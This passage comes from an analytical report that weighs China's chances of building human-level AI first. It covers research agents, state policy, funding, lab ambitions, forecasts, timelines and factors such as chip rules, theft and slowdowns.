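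The agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff.

AI agents are likely to take over junior work first, which affects China more because nearly half of its AI researchers are students. Students also learn judgment by running experiments, so a lab that gives all the routine work to agents could have fewer good senior researchers ten years later.

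### If AI learns judgment too

METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a job with no answer key. None of the designs was useful to METR's staff, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer.

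If people lose that advantage, a count of researchers will be a very poor measure of a country's research capacity. China's lead in NeurIPS authors is about 1,600 people. If the United States could run 700,000 agents as good as those researchers and China could run 100,000, that lead would offset about a quarter of 1% of the American advantage in agents. The American agents would probably also be better, because the leading labs would be running their newest models.

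Being a few months behind would also matter more. If the leading lab moved at twice the old pace, a Chinese lab that stayed six months behind would be missing what used to be a year of progress. At ten times the old pace, it would be missing five years of progress.

Progress may never become ten times faster, because even a brilliant AI agent has to wait for experiments to finish. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress at Anthropic within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and wasn't confident. China's best chance to benefit from its researchers is therefore before AI can replace them. They would have to put a Chinese lab in the lead before then, or find a method that needs far fewer chips.

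### Which agents can Chinese labs use?

Chinese labs have good agents of their own. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model any Chinese lab can download, scored almost as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of command-line work. There is less evidence about longer tasks. METR's log of time-horizon measurements up to May 2026 includes models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but the last Chinese model added was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025.

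OpenAI's figures show roughly how much a delay would matter. Its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. A lab seven months behind in October would have had agents that completed about 23%. If progress was steady, a lab three months behind would have had agents that completed about 36%.

American agents are harder for Chinese labs to get. Anthropic has cut off Chinese users, and the US government can restrict a model directly. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that a US export-control directive made Claude Fable 5 unavailable to the public in June 2026. Chinese labs seem to find ways around such limits, if Anthropic is right that three of them distilled its models on a large scale. But even full access to public models would leave them behind, because METR's data included three internal Anthropic models better than any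 the public had seen.

Hardware is less of a problem for running agents than for training models. Chips such as Nvidia's H20 run trained models better than their raw speed suggests, so counts in H100-equivalents may understate how many agents China can run.

No Chinese lab seems to have published figures like OpenAI's on how its researchers use agents, but the gap between public American and Chinese models is an indirect clue. Chinese models were about seven months behind on average up to December 2025. If the pace of American progress had doubled in October 2025 while the Chinese pace stayed the same, the gap would now be more than ten months, but it is three to seven months by most general measures. So either Chinese labs have sped up too, perhaps partly with agents, or much of the American speed-up is in models that nobody outside the labs can test.

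American labs also know things about using agents that Chinese labs can't learn by testing a finished model. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the company had redacted METR's report partly because the details could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. A researcher who has spent a year directing agents at Anthropic or OpenAI knows some of those details. So for now, automation may make the few senior people who move to China more valuable, even as it reduces the value of having many more graduates.

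## Do China's money, institutions and political aims put its talent to use?

Several Chinese labs are trying to build human-level AI, but the Chinese government mainly wants factories, hospitals and offices to use AI widely. The labs also have far less money than their American rivals. Competition among the Chinese labs has helped so far, and censorship probably slows their research only a little. Beijing's push for Chinese-made chips does more damage, at least for now.

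### What the government wants

Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to improve a wide range of industries and services. The main policy is "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and covers science, industry, public services and government. The latest five-year plan also makes robots and other "embodied AI" a target industry, according to Brookings.

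By contrast, Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that China's government is pursuing both frontier breakthroughs and wide use of AI. The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) in 2020. In 2023 the city published measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai launched its own program in April 2025. That month, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI.

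Part of this disagreement is about translation. Chinese documents use a term that literally means "general artificial intelligence", which English writers often translate as AGI. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, notes that the Chinese term means broadly capable AI, not necessarily AI that matches human intelligence. Johnson counts a 2023 "general AI" contest in Inner Mongolia, with more than 120 companies, as part of the move toward AGI. On Luong's reading, the contest was probably just for useful applications. Johnson also finds AGI ambitions in a 2018 speech by Xi that didn't use the term.

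BIGAI is harder to explain away because it openly aims at human-level AI. Its director, Zhu Songchun, formerly of UCLA, proposed in 2023 that China treat AGI as a new "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Mao-era program that produced nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite. ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* quotes him comparing AGI's influence to that of the atomic bomb. Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024) reports that a year later the chairman of the AI company iFlytek asked for a state-level AGI plan. They probably would not have asked if they had known of such a program. Cai (2025) reports that in March 2025 Zhu was still complaining that government agencies had a "severely inadequate understanding" of AI.

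Even the program Zhu wanted might not have helped China in the current race. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that BIGAI chose not to build very large language models. Zhu's best-known creation is Tong Tong, a virtual child who began with toys on a table and now does household chores in a simulated town. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he dismisses most of what companies say about AGI as a way to raise money.

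*China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes this interest in machines that act in the physical world as a Chinese path to AGI. China's work on robots could give it a head start if language models stall, but otherwise some of its best scientists are working on the wrong approach.

China's AI labs and chipmakers have conflicting aims on chip imports, so import policy is a test of the government's priorities. When Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Beijing limited imports to favor Chinese chips. A government that expected human-level AI in two or three years, and wanted it first, would probably have let its labs buy all they could. Limiting imports makes more sense if Beijing expects a much longer contest. Chinese leaders aren't acting as if human-level AI were close, though the decision doesn't prove they are indifferent to it.

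### The dispute over a Chinese race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI as the top recommendation in its annual report. Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

Critics pointed out that the report gave no evidence that China was racing to build AGI. Its almost 800 pages mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with the recommendation. Its definition of AGI was also confused, since it first required AI "as good as or better than" people and then AI that surpassed the sharpest minds at every task. A secret Chinese program might not appear in a public report, so the lack of evidence didn't prove that China wasn't racing, but it was a poor basis for a wartime-style program.

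DeepSeek's release of R1 two months later showed that a Chinese lab with AGI ambitions could get close to the frontier. This supports the claim that some Chinese companies are racing, but not that the state is. Luong's paper, which the Commission's own staff published in March 2026, describes "divergent national strategies" in which American labs bet on ever larger models while China relies on open models and rapid deployment. Luong leaves open whether China chose this approach or had to adopt it because it lacked chips.

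More recent official warnings concern other dangers. The technology chapters in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* cover data and China's attempt to control everything from chips to models. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports the commission's finding that the Chinese military wants Nvidia's best chips. In a joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) accuses Beijing of using copied American AI capabilities to make other countries dependent on cheap Chinese models. China could do all of this without a national program to build AGI first.

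### What the labs want

A company can build human-level AI even if its government has other priorities. Brookings named DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive as the exceptions in an industry that talks little about AGI, but there now seem to be more.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors this year that AGI takes priority over maximum profit, according to Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. The company had just raised outside money for the first time, at a valuation of about $52 billion. Liang kept firm control after the round (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*), so investors can't easily make him change course.

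Zhipu's two-year "Touch High" plan concentrates the company's resources on long tasks, teams of autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and safety, according to 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). At Tencent, the former OpenAI researcher Yao Shunyu wants to build a long-term AGI organization in China. But NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push* reports that he also thinks China's advantage may lie in smaller, more efficient models for everyday work.

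Some of this may be salesmanship. Zhipu's founder announced Touch High two days after the company sold HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) of new shares. Geopolitechs notes that statements about AGI by people at Chinese companies often reflect personal views, since the companies have no agreed definition of it. But American labs have the same incentive to talk up AGI, and few people doubt that they are trying to build it.

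A lab can also want AGI without caring much who builds it first. In Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster* (2026), the DeepSeek engineer Gao Xi says the opponent in AI "is not other model developers but the passing time". The company had just given away the software it uses to serve its models, and Liang expects to keep its most advanced models open too. This openness may well bring AGI sooner, but it makes any lead DeepSeek might gain over American labs harder to keep.

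### Following the money

The most quoted comparison, from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. American investment grew 160% that year and Chinese investment 32%, so the American total rose from about 12 times the Chinese total to about 23 times. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round, more than three times China's total for the year.

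The ratio is much smaller on other measures. The capital spending figures come from Luong and mostly represent data centers and equipment.

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |
| Private AI investment, 2013–2025 | $757 billion | $132 billion | 6 to 1 |
| The same, plus estimated state money | $778 billion | $316 billion | 2.5 to 1 |
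| Capital spending by large technology firms, 2025 | at least $350 billion | under $40 billion | about 9 to 1 |
| The same, with a higher estimate for China | at least $350 billion | $98 billion | about 3.6 to 1 |

State money makes Chinese and American AI funding hard to compare. Chinese governments set up "guidance funds", which invest in companies to earn a return and advance official goals. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that these funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, more than all the private Chinese AI investment Stanford HAI has counted since 2013. The American government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, according to another chapter of Stanford HAI's report.

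The table's 2.5 to 1 ratio comes from adding these sums to private investment, which probably overstates China's funding. The periods don't match, and a state fund's share of a private round could be counted twice. Hardly any of the $184 billion can have gone to DeepSeek or Moonshot, because both companies started in 2023, so a large total for "AI companies" is weak evidence of how much the frontier labs received.

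Other government support does not appear in investment figures. According to Luong, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut data centers' power bills by up to half. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized compute help leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses.

The 23 to 1 ratio also leaves out much of the private money behind Chinese labs. It excludes what Alibaba and ByteDance spend from their own budgets, the hedge fund profits that paid for DeepSeek, and public share offerings, which Stanford HAI counts separately. Chinese labs have begun to rely on these offerings. MiniMax, for example, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong.

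Capital spending is a better measure, since it covers what large companies spend on their own data centers. It is still incomplete for China, because Luong's list of cloud providers omits ByteDance. But the American lead is growing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Bloomberg Intelligence expected Chinese spending to stay flat. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion on AI in 2025.

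Chinese labs have less money by all these measures, and that holds their researchers back. Zhipu's $4 billion, which has to last until the end of 2027, is about a quarter of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025. But more money would help less than these ratios suggest as long as export controls keep the best chips out of China. Liang told investors that computing power was DeepSeek's biggest constraint, and that Chinese labs had the technical know-how but trailed the United States mainly in resources.

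### Can China reach the frontier without the rule of law?

In *China-AI forecasts*, Nathan Barnard (2024) argued that China's political system would keep it from seriously challenging American labs, however many talented people it had. A poor country can grow quickly by moving people into cities, saving a lot and copying existing technology. Once it has used up these gains, it has to develop new technology itself, which depends on new companies displacing old ones.

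Barnard argues that China's system keeps it from making full use of its talent. Well-connected people can profit from state contracts and protected markets instead of making better products. State firms keep workers and capital they don't need because layoffs might cause unrest. The Communist Party punishes entrepreneurs who become too powerful. Barnard counted 53 rich countries and territories, excluding oil states and microstates, and found that all had low corruption and basic legal order. Only Singapore and Hong Kong weren't democracies. He concluded that China needed legal reforms, which were very unlikely under Xi, but not necessarily democracy.

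As one example, Barnard wrote that China had arrested Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, but there is no public record of an arrest. In 2020, after Ma criticized regulators, they stopped the stock market listing of his finance company, Ant Group, and he largely disappeared from public view. This treatment still supports Barnard's argument, since other founders could see what had happened. But in February 2025 Xi invited Ma to a televised meeting with business leaders, so the pressure on entrepreneurs has not been constant.

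A reader replied that national averages matter little for AI. China's eight coastal provinces and municipalities have about 480 million people and produce half the country's output, or about $18,000 per person, which is close to the lower end of the range for rich countries. These regions are already among the leaders in batteries and electric cars. A country can also lead in one field while most of its economy is inefficient, as the Soviet Union did when it launched the first satellite.

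At the time, the best Chinese models were still below GPT-4, so Barnard's forecast looked reasonable. It looks much worse now that Chinese models trail by only months. His forecast about new companies has also held up badly. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both less than a year old when he wrote. They soon caught up with or passed much richer Chinese companies, and officials did not protect Alibaba or Baidu from them.

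A weaker version of Barnard's argument could still be right. His theory is that a country like China can catch up quickly but will have trouble when it has to lead, and no Chinese lab has yet led overall. But the shortage of chips explains this at least as well as corruption or weak courts do, so the record since 2024 can't show whether he is right. The mechanisms he describes would also take decades to affect the whole economy, so they are a poor guide if human-level AI is only a few years away.

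### Rival labs, pay, censors and chips

China has no single national project for its best researchers to join. Pooling the country's chips would give one lab much more compute, but competition between labs has probably used talent better so far. DeepSeek succeeded with an approach that no ministry had chosen. Because Chinese labs publish so much, rivals such as Z.ai could build on DeepSeek's methods within months.

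Neither the Shanghai AI Lab nor BIGAI, both state labs, is among China's leading developers of language models. The Shanghai AI Lab does basic research, helps set standards and trains people, according to a summary of a RAND study in Chan's newsletter. CSET's *Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* reports that BIGAI has room for a staff of 1,000 and has recruited some 30 top scientists. A state project could also waste its money. One commenter on Barnard's post blamed corruption for the failure of a well-funded, state-backed chip group linked to Tsinghua University.

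Low pay makes Chinese labs' budgets go further, but it also makes them lose some of the most sought-after researchers. Shares can make up some of the difference, and they are becoming easier to value. Zhipu and MiniMax are now listed in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek's funding round set a valuation for a company that had turned investors away for years. Employees of listed companies can also sell their shares without waiting for a buyer. This should help Chinese labs keep people, although there is little data on how much stock their researchers receive.

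Censorship adds work before a release. Under rules from 2023, companies must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the Chinese public, and the answers must reflect "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to keep two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions a model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Developers test the model on at least 300 randomly chosen questions from each bank. It has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

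But the rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, so a lab could build human-level AI internally without passing this test. The censored topics also have little to do with mathematics, programming or chip design, so the harm to research is probably small. If approval delays Chinese releases, the labs may be slightly closer to the frontier than their public models are.

Beijing may impose a more serious restriction, on exports of the most advanced models. News reports indicated that it was considering one, though Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference, notes that lab leaders felt no government pressure to close their models. Chinese labs could lose foreign users under such limits, and if the labs also stopped publishing, their methods would spread more slowly in both countries.

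The Chinese government's push for domestic chips is the form of state direction that most clearly hinders AI development today. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, Chan reports, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% of the market before 2023. US export controls caused much of this shift, but the Chinese government has added to it by limiting imports of chips that the US would allow. Engineers who could be improving models have to adapt their software to less mature hardware.

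Limiting chip imports could help China later. Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, planned to produce about 1.25 million AI chips together in 2026, and guaranteed customers give them money and practice. Chan expects export controls to slow Chinese AI in the near term but perhaps speed up China's chip industry later, and import limits probably have the same effects. In the meantime, the policy holds back labs and may not benefit them for years. Liang told DeepSeek's investors that he hoped to buy chips at a reasonable price so that he wouldn't have to make his own.

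## What do forecasters expect, and how much depends on timing?

Most forecasters expect an American company to build human-level AI first, but few have answered exactly that question. Many forecasts about China only predict which company will top a ranking on a given day. China's chances probably improve the longer human-level AI takes, because its chip shortage should ease and its many students will become experienced researchers.

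### AGI forecasts and leaderboard bets

The most direct forecast comes from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events and build up a track record. In its question *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), 61 forecasters gave Google's parent company, Alphabet, a 34.6% chance, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%. The remaining 26% covers all the Chinese labs together, along with Meta, xAI and everyone else.

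This is thin evidence, since Metaculus still had only 98 forecasters on the question by 2026, compared with about 1,900 on when general AI will arrive. The question about who will be first also stays open until the end of 2075, so forecasters may wait decades to find out whether they were right. The Information reported that Google DeepMind was also the favorite to develop AGI first in two markets on Manifold, where people bet play money.

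In 2025, State of AI, which publishes a yearly review of the field, made a bolder prediction about China, though not about AGI. According to its page *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, the prediction comes true if a Chinese lab takes first place on a major leaderboard of general ability, such as Arena. Leading in one skill isn't enough, so Kimi K3's first place for building web pages in July 2026 doesn't count. When State of AI last updated the page, Chinese models had reached Arena's top five but not first place, and it estimated that they were about one release cycle behind. By late November 2026, the best Chinese model ranked 22nd.

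There are several betting markets on related questions. Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* is about rankings on the Arena leaderboard. Lance!'s *Mercado de previsão sobre quem vai dominar a IA em 2026* (2026) and 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) report prices on Kalshi, another betting site. Manifold's *Where will the "AI revolution" first take place?* compares countries, but by economic growth.

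| Source | Date | What people are betting on | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | May 2026 | A Chinese company leads Arena at the end of 2026 | 8% |
| Lance!, citing Kalshi | August 2026 | Which company leads Arena at the end of 2026 | Anthropic 66%, OpenAI 14.5%, xAI 9.4% |
| 商傳媒, citing Kalshi | August 2026 | Which company leads LiveBench's coding ranking at the end of 2026 | Anthropic about 60%, no bids on DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu |
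| Manifold | undated | Which country's economy is first to grow at over 30% a year because of AI | United States 38%, China 22% |

These bets are a poor guide to who will build human-level AI. The Polymarket question had attracted less than $10,000 and the Manifold one only 24 traders. Kalshi's Arena market was much larger, at $8.7 million, but in August bettors gave Google and everyone else outside the three favorites a combined chance of only about 10%. By late November, Google held the top three places on Arena. Bettors missed that change just three months ahead, so their prices are weak evidence about 2030.

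Leaderboards can also lead people to credit the wrong country. In August, the American company Abacus.AI ranked fifth in coding on LiveBench with a model it had made by giving some extra training to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. Kimi K3 itself ranked ninth.

### What Chinese lab leaders expect

Leading Chinese researchers discussed China's chances of overtaking the United States at a Tsinghua University summit on January 10, 2026. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the chance of this happening in the next three to five years at 20%, according to Colville's *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (2026). eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) gives the estimate as below 20% and adds that one speaker thought even that might be "highly optimistic".

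Lin's main reason was compute. He said American labs had 10 to 100 times as much as Chinese labs and used a great deal of it for next-generation research, while Chinese labs needed most of theirs to serve customers. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, thought the gap might be widening, because American companies had many unreleased models.

Yao Shunyu, who had recently moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more hopeful. He thought a Chinese company could be the world's leading AI company in three to five years, and pointed to electric cars, where Chinese firms had risen to the top quickly. But he said that China would first need better chipmaking, more business customers and more basic research, and that its researchers still lacked "a risk-taking spirit".

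These people know Chinese labs far better than most forecasters do, but they aren't neutral. A lab leader who wants more chips has a reason to stress the shortage, and Yao had just taken a job that depends on Tencent catching up. They were also talking about overtaking American companies, which isn't the same as building human-level AI first. A Chinese lab could lead for a few months in 2029 and be behind again when human-level AI arrives, so its chance of building it first in that period is probably lower than its chance of leading at some point.

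### Wrong in both directions

Many Western writers on AI risk once underestimated China. In a 2023 podcast, Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture, dismissed the risk from non-Western countries as negligible. Others wrote that China had neither the resources nor the interest to compete on AGI. Nathan Barnard expected China's political system to hold it back, and Gwern Branwen expected Chinese labs to follow rather than lead.

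DeepSeek's R1 made some of these forecasts look badly wrong, and critics complained that few of the forecasters had admitted it. Leahy replied that he had described the situation at the time and had since changed his mind. That is a fair defense of a remark about risks at the time, but not of a forecast that China could not compete.

R1 didn't refute everything on the critics' list, though. It only roughly matched what American models could already do, which is consistent with the view that Chinese labs follow American ones. It also wasn't evidence of a state program to build AGI. A clearer sign of such a program would be the government pooling a large share of the country's chips in a project it controls.

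*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which an American company reaches superhuman AI first, in 2027. In mid-2026, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and its best lab is six months behind the American company. China's leader then nationalizes AI research and begins moving chips to a huge site beside a nuclear power plant. Chinese spies steal an American model in early 2027, but the American company stays ahead. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for superhuman AI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

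In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, three forecasters from the same group checked the scenario against events. They found that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. They still considered 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of compute and the six-month lag "basically right". Epoch's index put the lag at about four months, but the forecasters doubted that figure because it implied that China already had a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April. The national project hadn't happened by the predicted date.

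### Are the signs of a Chinese lead misleading?

In December 2026, Qian argued that Americans keep expecting China to win because they mistake the government's ambitions for achievements, raw resources for useful ones, and a few striking examples for the whole picture. Qian examines six supposed advantages, three in building AI (talent, electricity and data) and three in its use (sales, the popularity of open-weight models and how widely the economy adopts AI).

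Qian objects that a few famous researchers returning to China don't amount to a brain drain from America, where researchers from China made up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in 2025. Even a real brain drain would be too slow to change who leads during the period Qian is concerned with, when American labs might deliberately slow down.

Chinese and American labs start with much the same, mostly Western, internet data, despite the argument that China's surveillance system and giant apps give its labs more to train on. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content, apps such as WeChat block outsiders from collecting their data, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another.

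Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that initial training on raw text fell from 67% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. The share for post-training, in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback, rose from 5% to 55%. Post-training needs specially made tasks and examples, and China's industry for producing them is at a much earlier stage.

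Qian argues that power is of little use without chips. Qian also objects that China has less electricity per person than America, but this is less convincing because a data center needs spare power nearby, and it doesn't matter how many people share the rest.

Selling more products or running more robots also helps a country build human-level AI first only by bringing in money and experience. So Qian makes a good case against expecting China to take the lead in the next few years, but a much weaker one for the late 2030s, when slow changes in where people study and work will have had time to add up.

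### When will human-level AI arrive?

Two leaders of Google DeepMind expect human-level AI soon. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, even though his definition is one of the strictest. On November 25, according to Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. By "Minimal AGI" he means roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can.

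In 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. To qualify, the system must also be able to assemble a model car, which this report's definition does not require. The median forecast for a "weakly general" system was September 2027.

The *AI 2027* forecasters lengthened their timelines after publishing it, then shortened them again. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder, which is a step toward human-level AI, is an AI so good that a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that nobody deliberately slows progress down.

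Some prominent people in China expect a much longer wait. Colville reports that Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, said in December 2025 that AI wouldn't match humans for at least another 20 years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AI wouldn't surpass humans for "a very long time". If they are right, today's gap of a few months is almost irrelevant to who builds human-level AI first.

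### How the date changes China's chances

An early date favors the labs that lead now. If human-level AI is two or three years away, a Chinese lab would have little time to catch up, and it would have to do so mostly with chips that already exist or that factories are about to make. If it arrives in 2035, the teenagers who took PISA in 2025 will be about 25, old enough to work in AI research.

China's chipmaking could look very different by then. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* uses the history of the Dutch company ASML to estimate when China will make its own machines for printing circuits. It took 30 years to get from the first research tool using deep ultraviolet light (DUV) to mass production of 7-nanometer chips. China's leading toolmaker started in 2002, so at the same pace China would reach that point in 2032. Other ways of matching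 the two histories give dates as late as 2038, most of them around 2035. For the more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the estimates run from 2037 to 2044.

China may be moving faster than ASML did, since it can copy methods that work and skip those that failed. TrendForce (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that China had begun mass-producing its own DUV machines, and a report in The Information that it plans to build about five this year. That is few compared with the roughly 180 it imported between 2021 and 2024, and a factory may not be able to use a working machine profitably. China's EUV prototype can produce the right light but hasn't yet made a working chip.

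If labs still haven't built human-level AI by 2036, after another decade of ever larger training runs, compute probably wasn't the main obstacle. A country with many good researchers would then have a better chance of finding whatever was missing.

The effect of the date is easiest to see with numbers, which here are purely illustrative. Suppose China's chance of being first is 5% if human-level AI arrives by the end of 2028, 25% if it arrives from 2029 to 2035, and 45% if it arrives later. Its overall chance is

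overall chance = sum of (probability of each period × China's chance in that period)

Someone who expects an early date might give the three periods probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, while someone who expects a late one might give them 20%, 40% and 40%. The column between these two is a rough reading of the Metaculus forecast, based on the assumption that its range covers the middle half of the probability.

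| Arrival | China's assumed chance | Early date expected | Metaculus dates | Late date expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 5% | 60% | 32% | 20% |
| 2029 to 2035 | 25% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| After 2035 | 45% | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| **China's overall chance of being first** | | **15%** | **24%** | **29%** |

Two people who agree completely about Chinese labs can still differ by a factor of two on China's overall chance if they disagree about when human-level AI will arrive. But changing the dates alone can't raise the total above 45%, the highest chance assumed for any period. Raising the last figure to 60% would bring the total in the late column to 35%. Someone would have to believe both that human-level AI is far off and that China will probably be ahead by then to consider China the favorite.

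China's chances may not keep rising the longer human-level AI takes to arrive. America's compute advantage is currently growing, and AI that speeds up research could widen the leading labs' advantage long before it matches people at everything. In that case, Chinese labs would fall further behind each year.

### What could change the order

American labs might slow down on purpose. In September 2026, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI models so that work on their risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), President Trump opposed this, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

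An American slowdown wouldn't necessarily give China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American ones. If American companies kept building at full speed but released their models six months later, Chinese labs would have to wait longer for models to learn from, and the real gap might grow. If each doubling of compute is worth about three months, an American lab that gave up half its compute would lose about half its lead.

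A lasting slowdown is riskier, and how much riskier depends on how much Chinese labs achieve by themselves. Suppose both countries' models now gain 14 points a year on Epoch's index, China is 8 points behind, and American labs halve their pace to 7 points a year:

- If Chinese labs make all 14 points by themselves, they catch up in about 14 months.
- If they make 10 by themselves and get the rest by learning from the leader, they need about 20 months, because there is less to learn as the gap shrinks.
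- If they make only 6 by themselves, they never catch up.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US could accept a slowdown because its real advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, and AI increasingly turns compute into research labor. Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its chips and the US couldn't, or if export controls failed. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would not change which one is ahead at first, but it would delay human-level AI until years when China's chances are probably better.

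Theft could close the gap quickly. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents copy the weights of the best American model in under two hours, taking roughly 4% from each of about 25 servers. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later story on the blog of the same group, the AI Futures Project, also describes a Chinese lab that is more than six months behind and catches up through theft. The stories come from people who know one another, so the second adds little evidence to the first. But the danger seems real, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could yet protect itself against AI agents, according to the August update.

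Stealing human-level AI wouldn't make a Chinese lab first, because an American lab would already have built it. To be first, the Chinese lab would have to steal an earlier model and then improve it faster than its makers did, with fewer chips. If it progressed at two-thirds of the American speed, it would be two months behind six months after the theft.

Changes to the chip rules could have a longer-lasting effect. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay cites Institute for Progress projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without smuggling, and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. If Washington also allowed large exports of advanced chips, the ratio would fall to about 1.7. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that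 could let China close the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, but the projections support its claim.

Washington can't make these decisions freely. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* points out that China could respond to tougher rules by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. A war over Taiwan would be a far bigger shock, because Taiwan's factories make most of America's AI chips.

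A method that needs far less compute would help China most if the chips China already has were enough to build human-level AI with it. Suppose today's methods would need 1,000 units of compute, the best American lab has 100, and the best Chinese lab has 10. If a Chinese researcher found a method that needed 50 units, only the American lab could use it. If the method needed only 8, both labs could use it, and the lab that found it would probably be first.

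China's large number of researchers could matter most in making such a discovery. If every NeurIPS author were equally likely to make it, the discoverer would have a 41% chance of working in China and a 34% chance of working in the United States. The real odds are probably less favorable to China, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and American labs employ many people who no longer publish. A Chinese lab would also have to keep the method secret until it had finished training, and the best Chinese labs have mostly published their methods.
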